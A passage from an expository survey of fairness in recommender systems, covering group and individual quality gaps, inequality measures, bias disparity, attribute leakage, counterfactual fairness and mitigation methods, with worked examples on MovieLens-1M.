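A gap between groups may or may not be excusable when differences in activity explain it. *A Flexible Framework for Evaluating User and Item Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues) argues that fairness means distributing benefits according to merit and need, which may not mean equally. A service might reasonably give paying customers better results, for example. But the paper also describes a job site that learns from clicks and gives worse recommendations to women, or to people in areas with slow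 internet, because they click less, even though they are no less deserving of good ones.

It is also uncertain whether low activity causes poor recommendations or results from them. If poor recommendations make women use a service less, as Neophytou and colleagues' warning implies they might, comparing only equally active women and men would miss some of the harm. It would also leave out all the women who stopped using the service.

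To separate some of these possibilities, the tester can retrain the recommender on the same number of ratings from every user, say 15, and hide the same number for each user. If the gap disappears, differences in the amount of data were probably the cause. If it stays, the cause is more likely to be which films people rated. To find out whether bad recommendations drive people away, a company would have to follow new users over time, preferably after giving a random half of them a better recommender.

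The unadjusted gap is the right measure of whether a group gets worse recommendations, and the adjusted gap is useful for deciding what to do about any disparity.

### One number for many groups

With more than two groups, a tester needs a way to summarise several averages. Let $m_1,\dots,m_k$ be the average NDCG of *k* groups, in ascending order, and let $\bar m$ be the mean of these averages. Rampisela's thesis collects the measures in common use, including these:

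$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{range}&=m_k-m_1\\
\text{standard deviation}&=\sqrt{\tfrac1k\textstyle\sum_j(m_j-\bar m)^2}\\
\text{Gini}&=\frac{\sum_j(2j-k-1)\,m_j}{k\sum_j m_j}\\
\text{Atkinson}&=1-\frac{\bigl(\sum_j w_j\sqrt{m_j}\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j m_j}
\end{aligned}
$$

The worst-group score is simply $m_1$. Gini and Atkinson come from the study of income inequality, and both are 0 when all groups have the same average. In the Atkinson index, the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and may be equal or follow group size. The square roots make a difference between two low scores count for more than the same difference between two high ones. (This is the version for an "inequality aversion" of 0.5, the setting in the thesis. Higher settings emphasise the worst-off groups more.)

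The first row below uses the invented scores for ML-1M's seven age brackets, which range from 0.08 for the oldest users to 0.15 for users aged 25–34. The other rows use modified versions of those scores. All groups have equal weight.

| Scores | Range | Standard deviation | Worst group | Gini | Atkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven age brackets | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.010 |
| Every score halved | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.109 | 0.010 |
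| Every score 0.05 lower | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.187 | 0.032 |
| An extra group of two people who score 0 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.134 |

Halving every score also halves the range and standard deviation, so the recommendations look fairer even though everyone is worse off. The Gini and Atkinson indices stay the same, because they measure differences relative to the average. When every score falls by 0.05, the range and standard deviation stay the same, but Gini and Atkinson rise because the same differences are larger relative to the lower average. Only the worst-group score gets worse in both cases. Nobody can improve it by making recommendations worse for better-served groups, either.

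Adding two people with useless recommendation lists makes all five measures much worse. The Atkinson index is the easiest to protect against this. When each group is weighted by its number of users, the two extra people raise the index only from 0.0063 to 0.0066. But the weighted index also barely changes when a small group has a real problem. For the worst-group score, Rampisela and colleagues reduce the effect by averaging over the worst quarter of the groups. Setting a minimum group size is simpler and works for every measure.

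Tiny groups can badly distort generalised cross entropy, the measure that Deldjoo and colleagues proposed. It compares each group's share of the total score with the share that the tester considers fair, such as a twelfth each for 12 groups. The formula divides by each group's actual share, so a group with a score of zero makes the result infinite unless the tester first adds a small constant. In eight tests on ML-1M, Rampisela and colleagues got values below 0.3 six times and about 660 twice. By the formula, a value of 660 means that exactly one of the 12 groups had an average score of zero. This was very probably the smallest group, which had two people.

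### Twelve groups on ML-1M

Those eight tests are part of the most detailed recent study of quality gaps between groups whose members share several attributes. Rampisela and colleagues ran them on their 12 intersectional groups of ML-1M users, which have two to 279 people each, and ran similar tests on job applicants and Last.fm listeners.

The recommenders were four openly available language models (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each received up to 20 of a user's most recent items and had to suggest ten more, once with the user's attributes in the prompt and once without. Rampisela and colleagues report similar results for two conventional recommenders.

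GLM-4-9B without user attributes did best overall on ML-1M, with an average NDCG of 0.231. These are its results on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Test users | Groups | Average NDCG | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M (films) | 620 | 12 | 0.231 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| JobRec (job titles) | 523 | 36 | 0.041 | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| LFM-1B (music) | 16,611 | 29 | 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.462 |

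Rampisela and colleagues conclude that gaps between groups grow as a tester combines more attributes, so testing gender, age and occupation one at a time can miss unfairness. They also find larger differences between individuals than between groups, so recommendations that look fair for groups can still be very unequal for the people in them.

The Atkinson index allows a more exact comparison, because it splits total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them:

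$$1-\text{Atk}_{\text{individuals}}=(1-\text{Atk}_{\text{between}})(1-\text{Atk}_{\text{within}})$$

For GLM-4-9B on ML-1M, the index was 0.636 across individuals and only 0.015 between groups, so nearly all of it came from differences within groups. A user's gender, age group and working status were therefore almost no help in predicting how good that user's recommendations were.

Comparing groups nearly always shows less inequality than comparing individuals, because averages vary less than the scores behind them. Combining attributes, like dividing users into 21 occupations, creates more and smaller groups, which widens the gaps between them by chance.

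The published figures make it possible to check how much of the variation between groups could be chance. The F-statistic, another of the measures that Rampisela and colleagues report, compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups:

$$F=\frac{\sum_j n_j(m_j-\bar x)^2/(k-1)}{\sum_j\sum_{u\in j}(x_u-m_j)^2/(N-k)}$$

$x_u$ is one user's score, $\bar x$ is the average over all *N* users, and $n_j$ is the size of group *j*. If the groups made no difference, *F* would be around 1. For GLM-4-9B on ML-1M it was 0.468, and the highest value in the eight tests was 1.645. With 12 groups and 620 users, *F* must exceed about 1.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the differences between groups were not significant in any of the eight tests.

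The Gini of 0.130 between groups is therefore no evidence that GLM-4-9B served some of the 12 groups worse than others, nor does it show that the model served them equally well. For the eight men aged 50 or over who did not work, the average score has a margin of error of about 0.23 either way, which is as large as the average. Even for the 91 working women aged 25–49, the margin is about 0.07.

The music results are more convincing. *F* ranged from 1.809 to 4.385, and all eight values exceed the threshold of about 1.5 for that many groups. Scores like these violate some assumptions of the test, so the thresholds are approximate. With 16,611 test users, even fairly small differences are detectable. Some of these groups probably did get worse recommendations.

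Most of the high inequality between individuals on ML-1M reflects the difference between getting at least one hit and getting none. GLM-4-9B recommended at least one wanted film to only 38% of users, so the other 62% scored 0. Even if the 38% had all had the same score, the Gini would have been 0.62, compared with the reported 0.705. A user can score 0 because the recommendations didn't suit their taste, or because they would have enjoyed the ten suggested films but happened to rate others next. Testing each user on several periods would help to separate bad luck from consistently bad service.

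The choice of measure can reverse the models' fairness ranking. Among the eight tests, Llama-3.1-8B without user attributes looked fairest by standard deviation between individuals, which was the lowest at 0.262, but it also had the lowest average NDCG, 0.140. By Gini it was the least fair, at 0.799, and GLM-4-9B, which had the highest standard deviation, was the fairest. Rampisela and colleagues found no measure of individual fairness that consistently ranked models in the same order as any measure of group fairness, so a tester who lacks users' attributes cannot rely on individual fairness measures to assess group fairness.

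The stakes are highest for job recommendations, but the evidence on them is the weakest. GLM-4-9B found a suitable job title for only about 5% of users. The cross-entropy scores imply that between 21 and 28 of the 36 groups got no hits, depending on the model and prompt. Half of the groups had seven people or fewer, and most of these would be expected to average zero even if the model treated every applicant alike. Finding out whether people with different degrees or amounts of experience get equally good job recommendations would take a much larger test and a much better recommender.

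## Testing whether recommendations depend on the attribute

Recommendations can be equally good for men and women and still follow gender stereotypes. *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) compared four recommenders by precision, the share of the top ten films that the user wanted. Each recommender had similar precision for men and women, yet men's lists contained more action films and women's lists more romances. Comparing precision doesn't reveal this difference, because a wanted romance and a wanted action film raise precision equally.

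### Equal scores, different genres

To measure the difference, Kheya and colleagues calculate what share of each user's top 50 films belongs to each genre, counting a film with two genres as half of each. They average these shares for men and for women, take the absolute difference in each genre, and add up the differences. Half of that total is the part of the average list that would have to change genre for the two to match. Five ordinary recommenders gave these results on ML-1M:

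| Recommender | NDCG | Total genre difference | Part of the list that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.018 | 0.020 | 1% |
| ItemKNN | 0.038 | 0.088 | 4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.152 | 0.178 | 9% |
| VAE-CF (compresses and rebuilds a user's history) | 0.147 | 0.255 | 13% |
| NeuMF (neural matrix factorisation) | 0.134 | 0.310 | 15% |

A difference between men's and women's lists doesn't by itself show discrimination, because the two groups have different viewing habits. Romances make up about 20% of women's ratings in ML-1M and 13% of men's, so lists that followed everyone's habits exactly would differ too. Kheya and colleagues' measure ignores what either group had watched, so totals that aren't close to zero don't justify their conclusion that all five discriminate. UserKNN has the smallest difference, but its lists suited hardly any users, with an NDCG of 0.018.

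An overall score can also hide real failures that cancel out. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, simulated a job site with 8,000 users and 300 vacancies, on which men and women had the same interests. The recommenders learned from records that left out some of the women's interest in managerial jobs and some of the men's interest in administrative ones. The overall NDCG gap between men and women stayed near zero however much was missing, even though women got worse recommendations for managerial jobs and men got worse ones for administrative jobs.

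Taturyan and colleagues find such gaps by splitting each user's NDCG into the parts that different categories contribute. In the earlier example of a three-film list with an NDCG of 0.92, the film in first place contributed 0.61 and the film in third place 0.31. If the first was an action film and the third a romance, those are the user's scores for the two genres. The tester then compares men's and women's average scores for each genre. Taturyan and colleagues point out that a gap in romance may partly reflect how many women and men want romances.

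Unlike genre shares, this measure counts only films that the user wanted. Kheya and colleagues propose training a model to equalise genre shares. On ML-1M, Taturyan and colleagues found that this closed the gap in romance by roughly halving women's score for that genre.

### Comparing a group's list with its history

Bias disparity measures whether a recommender exaggerates a preference that a group already had. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, start from the preference ratio, which is the share of a group's choices that fall in one category. The tester computes it once for the group's history and once for its recommendations:

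$$\text{bias disparity}=\frac{\text{PR}_{\text{recommended}}-\text{PR}_{\text{history}}}{\text{PR}_{\text{history}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the category has the same share in both, and 0.2 means that its share is a fifth larger in the recommendations. Tsintzou and colleagues first divide each ratio by the category's share of the catalogue, but this division cancels out. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues omit it in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, where they apply the measure to the gender of recommended musicians.

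On ML-1M, Tsintzou and colleagues used UserKNN and looked only at action films and romances. They kept the 981 men and 278 women with at least 90 ratings in those two genres. The percentages below are approximate conversions of their figures:

| Group and genre | Share of history | Share of recommendations | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, action | 70% | 84% | 0.20 |
| Men, romance | 29% | 14% | −0.51 |
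| Women, action | 49% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Women, romance | 51% | 42% | −0.17 |

UserKNN exaggerated the men's preference for action but reversed the women's slight preference for romance. The women still got far more romances than the men did, so a tester who compared only the two groups' lists would see a stereotype. Comparing the women's lists with their own histories would show that they got fewer romances than they had chosen.

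Both of the men's values reflect a shift of about 14 percentage points from romance to action. The values look very different because men had watched less romance than action, so the relative change is larger for romance. The shares are therefore worth reporting alongside the disparity.

Men outnumbered women in these data, so men's tastes might have dominated. When Tsintzou and colleagues repeated the test with a random sample of 278 men, the women's disparity shrank from 0.17 to 0.11 for action and from −0.17 to −0.10 for romance. They conclude that the imbalance was not the cause, but both disparities shrank by more than a third, so the imbalance may well have been part of the cause.

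In simulations with two equal groups, each preferring a different category, UserKNN maintained or weakened a group's preference if at most 60% of the group's choices came from its favourite category. Above 60%, it strengthened the preference sharply, often until nearly all recommendations came from that category. Tsintzou and colleagues then let simulated users accept about seven of every ten recommendations and retrained the system on the result. They repeated this five times, and strong preferences grew stronger with each round.

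### Three measures of parity

Recommendation parity does not take users' histories into account. Testers cannot check its strict form film by film on ML-1M because many of the dataset's thousands of films appear in too few recommendation lists, so they use summary measures. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth compared several of these measures in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026).

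The item ratio is the share of women among the people to whom a recommender offers a given film. If it offers *Heat* to 100 people and 40 of them are women, the film's ratio is 0.40. Women are 28.3% of ML-1M users, so the distance between the film's ratio and the share of women in the dataset is 0.117. The tester averages these distances over all films, and a perfect score is 0.

No real system would reach 0, because a film that appears in only one list has a ratio of either 0 or 1. Even if gender had no influence, the average distance would be about 0.11 by chance if each film appeared in ten lists, and 0.04 if each appeared in a hundred. Item ratios can therefore be compared only between tests with similar numbers of recommendations per film.

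Rank correlation compares one combined list per group. The tester counts how often each film appears in women's recommendations, ranks the films by that count, and does the same for men. Kendall's tau then compares the order of every pair of films. If the women's ranking is *Emma*, *Heat*, *Alien* and the men's is *Emma*, *Alien*, *Heat*, two pairs agree and one disagrees, which gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Vassøy and colleagues use an extended version for lists that contain different films. Its value is 1 for identical lists and −1 for lists with no film in common.

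The third measure is attribute leakage from the list. A simple way to guess a user's gender from a list uses each film's demographic ratio, the share of its past ratings that came from the smaller group. Suppose 90 women and 110 men have rated *Clueless*:

$$\frac{90}{90+110}=0.45$$

Women gave 24.6% of all ratings in ML-1M, so this film leans strongly towards women. To score a user, the tester takes the median ratio of the films on that user's list. For a list of *Emma* (0.60), *Clueless* (0.45) and *Alien* (0.20), the score is 0.45.

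The AUC is then the proportion of woman–man pairs in which the woman has the higher score. If two women have medians of 0.45 and 0.25 and two men have medians of 0.30 and 0.20, the woman scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC below 0.5 also reveals gender, since reversing every guess turns an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6.

### From lists to representations

Many researchers test the user representation rather than the list of recommendations. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, justify this by imagining a button that tells a film site to ignore the user's gender. A user who pressed it would expect every film's predicted score to be independent of gender. Checking this for every item is impractical when there may be millions, so they require the user's embedding to be independent of gender. If the system computes all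 its scores from that embedding, the scores must be independent of gender too.

Even if a user's embedding contains their gender, the recommendations may not depend on it, because the embedding could store gender in a number that never affects the order of the films. Someone could then read the user's gender from the embedding but not from the list of films.

Recommendations can be independent of gender and of age separately but still depend on the two combined, as Bose and Hamilton acknowledge. If a site recommended *Heat* only to younger women and older men, and the four combinations of age and gender were equally common, nobody could infer a user's gender or age just from whether the site recommended the film. But anyone who also knew that the user was young could tell the user's gender.

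### Lists that hide what representations reveal

Vassøy and colleagues tested whether leakage from representations is a good guide to leakage from lists. They used eight recommenders:

| Recommender | How it chooses films |
|---|---|
| Rand | at random |
| POP | the most popular films |
| Dem. POP | the most popular films within the user's own group |
| Max Division | the films that divide the groups most, offered to the group that prefers them |
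| VAE | from a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the user's history |
| VAErel | as VAE, after adding or removing films to disguise the user's group |
| VAE2adv | as VAErel, with a second set of classifiers to find clues that the first set missed |
| VAEafrl* | as VAE, with a filter that adversarial training has taught to remove the attribute |

The ML-1M tests covered gender and a two-way split by age. The smaller age group has 23.6% of users, which matches the share aged 45 or over. Each recommendation list had 40 films, and none of the test users were in the training data.

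They also generated artificial datasets, normally with 4,000 users, 4,000 items and 30% of the users in the smaller group. A setting called epsilon controlled how much the groups' tastes overlapped, from no overlap at 0 to almost complete overlap at 1. In further tests, they varied the number of users and the size of the smaller group.

Vassøy and colleagues used a neural classifier to predict the attribute from recommendation lists, in addition to the median demographic ratio. They first trained it to learn which films the same people tend to like, so that it would not rely on coincidences involving rare films.

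The fair models were trained on ML-1M many times with different settings. As the models removed more information about gender or age, a classifier's AUC for predicting the attribute fell, both from user representations and from recommendation lists. The AUC for lists came close to 0.5 while the AUC for representations was still about 0.6. For gender, this means the classifier would rank a random woman above a random man about 60% of the time using their representations, but close to 50% of the time using their lists.

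Models with the same leakage from representations also differed in leakage from lists. On ML-1M, VAE2adv and VAEafrl* followed separate curves. In artificial data with fairly similar groups, VAErel had the same list leakage as VAEafrl*, although VAErel's representation AUC was about 0.04 worse. This was the opposite of the pattern on ML-1M. A tester who ranked models by their representations could therefore choose a model whose lists depended more on gender.

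Removing the attribute from the representations generally made the lists more alike. Vassøy and colleagues argue that once the lists reach 0.5, further removal will probably make recommendations worse without improving parity. It may still be worthwhile for privacy, though, because an intruder or a business partner might obtain the embeddings.

An AUC of 0.5 on recommendation lists shows only that the classifiers failed to predict the attribute. The neural classifier often missed small differences that the median ratio detected, even though it had the ratios as input. In a toy test where averaging the ratios would have given an AUC of about 0.6, it routinely stayed at 0.5 after the researchers added some noise. It also became unstable when the smaller group made up less than 22.5% of users, which is not far below the share of older users in ML-1M. Vassøy and colleagues recommend trusting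 whichever method scores best on average, and they accept that an ideal classifier might detect more differences. The groups' recommendations could also differ below the top 40 films.

### Why earlier studies got perfect scores

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of 0.5 for representations on MovieLens, but the best model tested by Vassøy and colleagues only got down to about 0.6. They give two explanations for the difference.

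Most of those studies tested users who were already in the training data. A model can learn how each of these users' embeddings relates to their gender and remove that relationship. The classifier then fails to predict their gender, but the model has not learned how to hide the gender of a new user. Ordinary matrix factorisation is especially prone to this problem because it learns embeddings only for users in its training data.

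In other cases the classifier may have scored 0.5 because it overfitted. An overfitted classifier memorises the people in its training data and predicts at random for everyone else, so it scores 0.5 whether or not the embeddings contain gender.

A simple check for the second problem is to run the same classifier on a model that was not designed to hide the attribute. If the classifier can't detect gender there, its failure on a supposedly fair model is not evidence that the model hides gender. Checking for the first problem requires testing on new users, which a site that keeps gaining members needs to do anyway.

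### Random lists and popular films

Vassøy and colleagues also ran the measures on recommenders whose fairness is easy to judge. Random selection and overall popularity apply the same rule to everyone, whereas Dem. POP and Max Division discriminate by design. On artificial data, the results were broadly these:

| Recommender | Leakage from lists | Item ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
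| Rand | almost none | good | −1, the worst possible |
| POP | often clear | usually the best | usually the best |
| Dem. POP and Max Division | nearly complete until tastes mostly overlap | worst | worst or close to it |

Random selection fails on rank correlation because chance determines which films are recommended most often to each group. Two random sets of 40 films from a catalogue of 4,000 would share an average of 0.4 films. Random selection has a good but not perfect item ratio because each film appears in few lists.

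The popularity model leaks gender because it leaves out films the user has already seen. Suppose *Heat* is among the most popular films, and 60% of men and 20% of women have seen it. The model will then recommend it to the remaining 40% of men and 80% of women. Women's lists therefore contain more of the films that men prefer. This pushed the AUC from demographic ratios below 0.5, while the neural classifier learned the reversed pattern and scored above 0.5.

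Vassøy and colleagues claim that leakage from representations is an upper limit on leakage from lists, but this holds only if the list depends on the user through the representation alone. Filtering out films the user has seen breaks that condition. The popularity model, for example, has no representation of the user, yet its filtered lists can reveal gender. A tester can separate leakage due to filtering from leakage through the representation by also scoring the lists before the system removes seen films.

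### Scoring guesses about age and occupation

When an attribute has more than two categories, as age and occupation do, the way a tester scores a classifier's guesses can change the result. A tester who uses accuracy, the obvious choice, might conclude that embeddings leak age only if the classifier is right more than 34.7% of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing "25–34" for everybody.

That conclusion can be badly wrong. Take just the 2,096 users aged 25–34 and the 380 aged 56 or over. Suppose the embeddings form two clusters, and 80% of the older users but only 20% of the younger ones are in cluster B. Cluster B then contains 304 older and 419 younger users, so "25–34" is still the best guess in both clusters. Accuracy is 84.7%, the same as without the embeddings. But if the classifier ranks everyone in cluster B as more likely to be older, and ties count half, then

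$$\text{AUC}=0.8\times0.8+\tfrac12(0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8)=0.80$$

The embeddings contain a lot of information about age, and accuracy shows none of it because the older group is so small.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, compute an AUC for every pair of categories and average the results with equal weight. For ordinary matrix factorisation on ML-1M, their classifiers scored 0.84 for age, 0.77 for gender and 0.60 for occupation.

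These numbers are not directly comparable either. Gender has only one pair of groups, while the seven age brackets form 21 pairs, including some that are easy to tell apart, such as under-18s and people aged 56 or over. A higher average for age therefore does not necessarily mean that the model would separate older from younger users better than women from men.

Occupation has 210 pairs, and farmers against tradesmen count as much in the average as programmers against college students. Li and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, which would contain only three or four of the 17 farmers. An average of 0.60 could also hide a few occupations that are easy to recognise, perhaps school students and retired people. Reporting each pair separately, with the number of users in each occupation, would show which pairs have the most leakage. Accuracy is still useful for measuring how often someone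 could name a user's exact age bracket.

### If the same user had a different gender

Parity compares groups, but a user may want to know whether being a woman changed her own recommendations. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Li and colleagues apply this to recommendation lists. Let *Z* be the user's gender, *X* the facts about the user that gender does not influence, and $L_{z'}$ the list the user would have received if the gender had been $z'$. For every possible list $\ell$ and every other gender $z'$, counterfactual fairness requires that

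$$P(L_z=\ell\mid X=x,Z=z)=P(L_{z'}=\ell\mid X=x,Z=z)$$

The probabilities allow for randomness in the recommender. Both sides describe users with the same *x* and the same actual gender.

"Had the gender been different" can mean two things. In the narrow sense, someone changes the gender on a user's profile and leaves everything else the same. Kheya and colleagues mention earlier research in which changing the gender in a job search, with the same qualifications, affected access to highly paid positions. This test is easy to run and detects systems that use the gender field directly. But ordinary matrix factorisation doesn't use the field, so it always passes, however strongly its recommendations correlate with gender.

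The broader meaning of dependence includes everything that gender has influenced. In Li and colleagues' causal diagram, arrows lead from the sensitive attribute to the user's history, then to the embedding, and then to the recommendation list. Carla, who rated *Emma* 5 and *Heat* 2 in the toy table, might have watched and liked different films if she had grown up as a man. Keeping her ratings fixed in a test would therefore leave part of the effect of her gender in place.

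Nobody can observe the ratings that Carla would have given if her sensitive attribute had been different. Those ratings may depend on whether she would still have had the same friends, the same job and the same film adverts. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) requires one to decide first which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

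ML-1M also records almost nothing that could serve as *X*, since even occupation may depend on gender. With so little held fixed, the definition comes close to comparing all women with all men. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues more generally that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence.

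Parity alone does not ensure that recommendations are independent of gender. Suppose half of the women and half of the men like dramas, and a site recommends *Emma* to the women who like dramas and to the men who don't. Half of each group gets the film, so parity holds, but changing a person's gender while keeping their taste the same would change the recommendation. Rosenblatt proposes preserving the order of individuals within each group, which would rule this out because the site puts men who don't like dramas ahead of men who do.

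Li and colleagues test for counterfactual fairness by checking whether a classifier can recover the attribute from the embeddings. A high AUC is a warning sign, but an AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that each person's list would have stayed the same if their attribute had been different. Another reason for caution is that when Kheya and colleagues tested one of Li and colleagues' models on ML-1M, its total difference in genre shares was 0.259, compared with 0.178 for ordinary matrix factorisation. The two models differed in other ways, so removing gender from the embeddings may not have caused the increase.

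### Separating fair from unfair influence

Counterfactual fairness in the broad sense removes every effect of the attribute, including effects that users may welcome. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, object that this stops recommendations from reflecting legitimate personal taste. Their example is a shopping site that recommends chopsticks to East Asian users, which few people would find offensive. On a job site, it may be fair for age to affect recommendations through experience.

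Path-specific fairness therefore divides the attribute's influence into separate causal routes. Zhu and colleagues assume that one hidden variable, $U_f$, carries all the fair influence and another, $U_b$, carries the unfair influence, such as stereotypes and the effects of earlier recommendations. They then imagine a user whose attribute changes from *s* to $s'$ along the unfair routes only. With *R* for the user's predicted interactions, the bias is

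$$E\bigl[R(U_f(s),U_b(s'))\mid x,s\bigr]-E\bigl[R(U_f(s),U_b(s))\mid x,s\bigr]$$

and a fair system brings it to zero.

Suppose a job site shows a nursing advert to 10% of men and 30% of women. Of the 20-point difference, 5 points come from women's greater interest in care work and 15 from the site having shown them more nursing adverts in the past. If only the effect of past adverts is considered unfair, removing it would lower the women's figure to 15%, so the bias is 15 − 30 = −15 points. Path-specific fairness would allow the remaining difference between 10% and 15%, but strict parity would not.

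Knowing that the split is 5 and 15 is hard because someone must first decide which influences are fair. Zhu and colleagues treat every influence as unfair unless there is a justification for it, but people will disagree about the justifications. For example, if women are more interested in care work because of what they learned at school, some people may see that interest as a legitimate taste and others as another effect of stereotypes.

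The method also assumes that the causal diagram is right and that no unmeasured factor distorts the relationships in it. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) explains that observed data can't confirm such assumptions, and that a larger dataset doesn't reduce the harm from a wrong one.

To tell the two hidden variables apart, Zhu and colleagues need examples of recommendations that users consider unfair. On data from LinkedIn, they used job adverts that people had dismissed. But someone may dismiss an advert because of the salary or the commute, so a dismissal is weak evidence of unfairness.

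Nobody knows the true fair and unfair effects in real data, so Zhu and colleagues also built simulated versions of ML-1M and a video game dataset. They trained a model with 200 hidden dimensions on the real ratings and, in their main comparison, labeled 50 of those dimensions unfair. The sensitive attributes were also artificial. These tests can show whether the method recovers the division the researchers created, but not which differences between women and men in ML-1M are unfair.

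A working service can test directly whether its recommendations create some of the difference between women's and men's choices. It can't assign users a gender at random, but it can randomise what they see. For example, it could show half of its new users a start page chosen without personal data and the other half the usual recommendations. If women's and men's later choices differed less in the first group, the usual recommendations were probably creating part of the difference. The experiment would not measure the effect of stereotypes that people had learned before they joined.

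## Narrowing quality gaps through data, training and re-ranking

A company that finds a quality gap can change the data, change the goal of training or re-rank the finished lists. Researchers mostly work on training, though Vassøy and Langseth's survey includes methods of all three kinds.

The gap between men and women can shrink because women's lists improve or because men's get worse. Many papers report only the overall score and the gap, which doesn't show which of these happened. But on ML-1M, where men are 71.7% of users, the two group averages are easy to recover:

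$$\text{women}=\text{overall}-0.717\times\text{gap}\qquad\text{men}=\text{overall}+0.283\times\text{gap}$$

### Dropping men or duplicating women

Resampling evens out the groups before training, either by dropping data from the larger one or by duplicating data from the smaller one. On ML-1M this would mean:

| Method | Ratings discarded or copied | Women's share of ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
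| Drop 2,622 men at random | about 456,000 discarded (46% of the dataset) | 45% |
| Add 2,622 copies of women | about 378,000 copied | 45% |
| Drop men's ratings until the totals match | 507,329 discarded (51%) | 50% |
| Copy women's ratings until the totals match | 507,329 copied | 50% |

Dropping men's ratings also removes information about the films, which is used for women's recommendations too. Duplicating a rating adds no new information and only makes its error count twice in training.

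*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* dropped data at random until both groups had equal amounts, then retrained the recommenders. Boratto and colleagues repeated this in their 2022 comparison. These are the results for gender on ML-1M, with the group scores worked out from the formulas above:

| Recommender | Gap in NDCG | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.151 → 0.142 | 0.113 → 0.112 |
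| UserKNN | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.146 → 0.138 | 0.115 → 0.114 |
| Most popular films | 0.035 → 0.030 | 0.120 → 0.112 | 0.085 → 0.082 |

The gaps shrank by 14% to 23%, but only because men got worse recommendations. Women gained nothing.

Melchiorre and colleagues duplicated women's listening histories in their Last.fm data until the training set had as many women as men. They did not change the test users. For SLIM, the most accurate recommender, the gap between men's and women's NDCG narrowed from 0.063 to 0.060, but both groups' scores fell, from 0.378 to 0.372 for men and from 0.315 to 0.312 for women. Women's scores fell in all five personalised recommenders, by 0.001 to 0.009. They rose only in the popularity model, which had already scored slightly higher for women than for men.

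Melchiorre and colleagues call the reduction in the gaps marginal but still valuable, since most of the recommenders did not get significantly worse overall. That seems generous, because the method was supposed to help women but did not.

### Adding artificial users and ratings

Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2019) added invented users to the training data and chose their ratings so that the model's errors would differ less between groups of real users. Boratto and colleagues reran this method too, measuring error by RMSE, the typical size of a prediction error in stars. On ML-1M, the gap between men and women stayed at 0.034 stars, and the gap between younger and older users grew from 0.034 to 0.040.

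On a Last.fm dataset with only 268 users, adding the artificial users reduced the gender gap from 0.145 to 0.029. However, the original model was unusually inaccurate there, with an RMSE of 1.490 when most others scored between 1.145 and 1.255. The artificial users lowered its RMSE to 1.189, so the gap may have narrowed mainly because the method improved a poor model.

Another approach adds links between real users and items. Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, tested it on recommenders that treat users and films as points in a network and ratings as links between them. The method comes from *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) and starts from a trained model:

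1. Find the group with the lower NDCG on a set of held-back ratings.
2. List possible new links between that group's users and films. The 2023 paper found that it helped to consider only users whose lists had contained nothing they wanted.
3. Choose the links that minimise

$$(\text{NDCG}_1-\text{NDCG}_2)^2+0.5\,D$$

where *D* measures how far the new network departs from the old one. The program uses a smooth approximation of NDCG here, because it can't optimise the real one directly.

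4. Produce new recommendations with the same model and the enlarged network.

Here are five of the nine results for gender on ML-1M. The group scores are based on the assumption that men were better served, as they were in the 2022 comparison.

| Recommender | Gap in NDCG | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGL | 0.018 → 0.000 | 0.130 → 0.130 | 0.112 → 0.130 |
| LightGCN | 0.017 → 0.001 | 0.130 → 0.130 | 0.113 → 0.130 |
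| NGCF | 0.023 → 0.013 | 0.141 → 0.141 | 0.118 → 0.128 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.022 → 0.004 | 0.138 → 0.062 | 0.116 → 0.058 |
| AutoCF | 0.008 → 0.000 | 0.074 → 0.000 | 0.066 → 0.000 |

The first three rows show the desired result, with women's lists improving and men's staying as good as before. In the last row, the gap vanished because the recommender stopped working for everyone. AutoCF would rate as highly as SGL if judged only by the gap.

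Some of the improvement for women may come from the method's greater use of the held-back ratings. It picks links that raise women's scores on those ratings, while the original model used them only to decide when to stop training. Retraining the original model with the held-back ratings included would show how much this matters.

The method did worse on small datasets. On records of places people visited in New York, the gender gap widened for at least seven of the nine recommenders. Most of these gaps were already small, and Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues suggest that in small datasets the gap in the held-back ratings may differ from the one in the test ratings. The method would then be correcting a gap that doesn't exist in the test ratings.

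### Penalising unfairness during training

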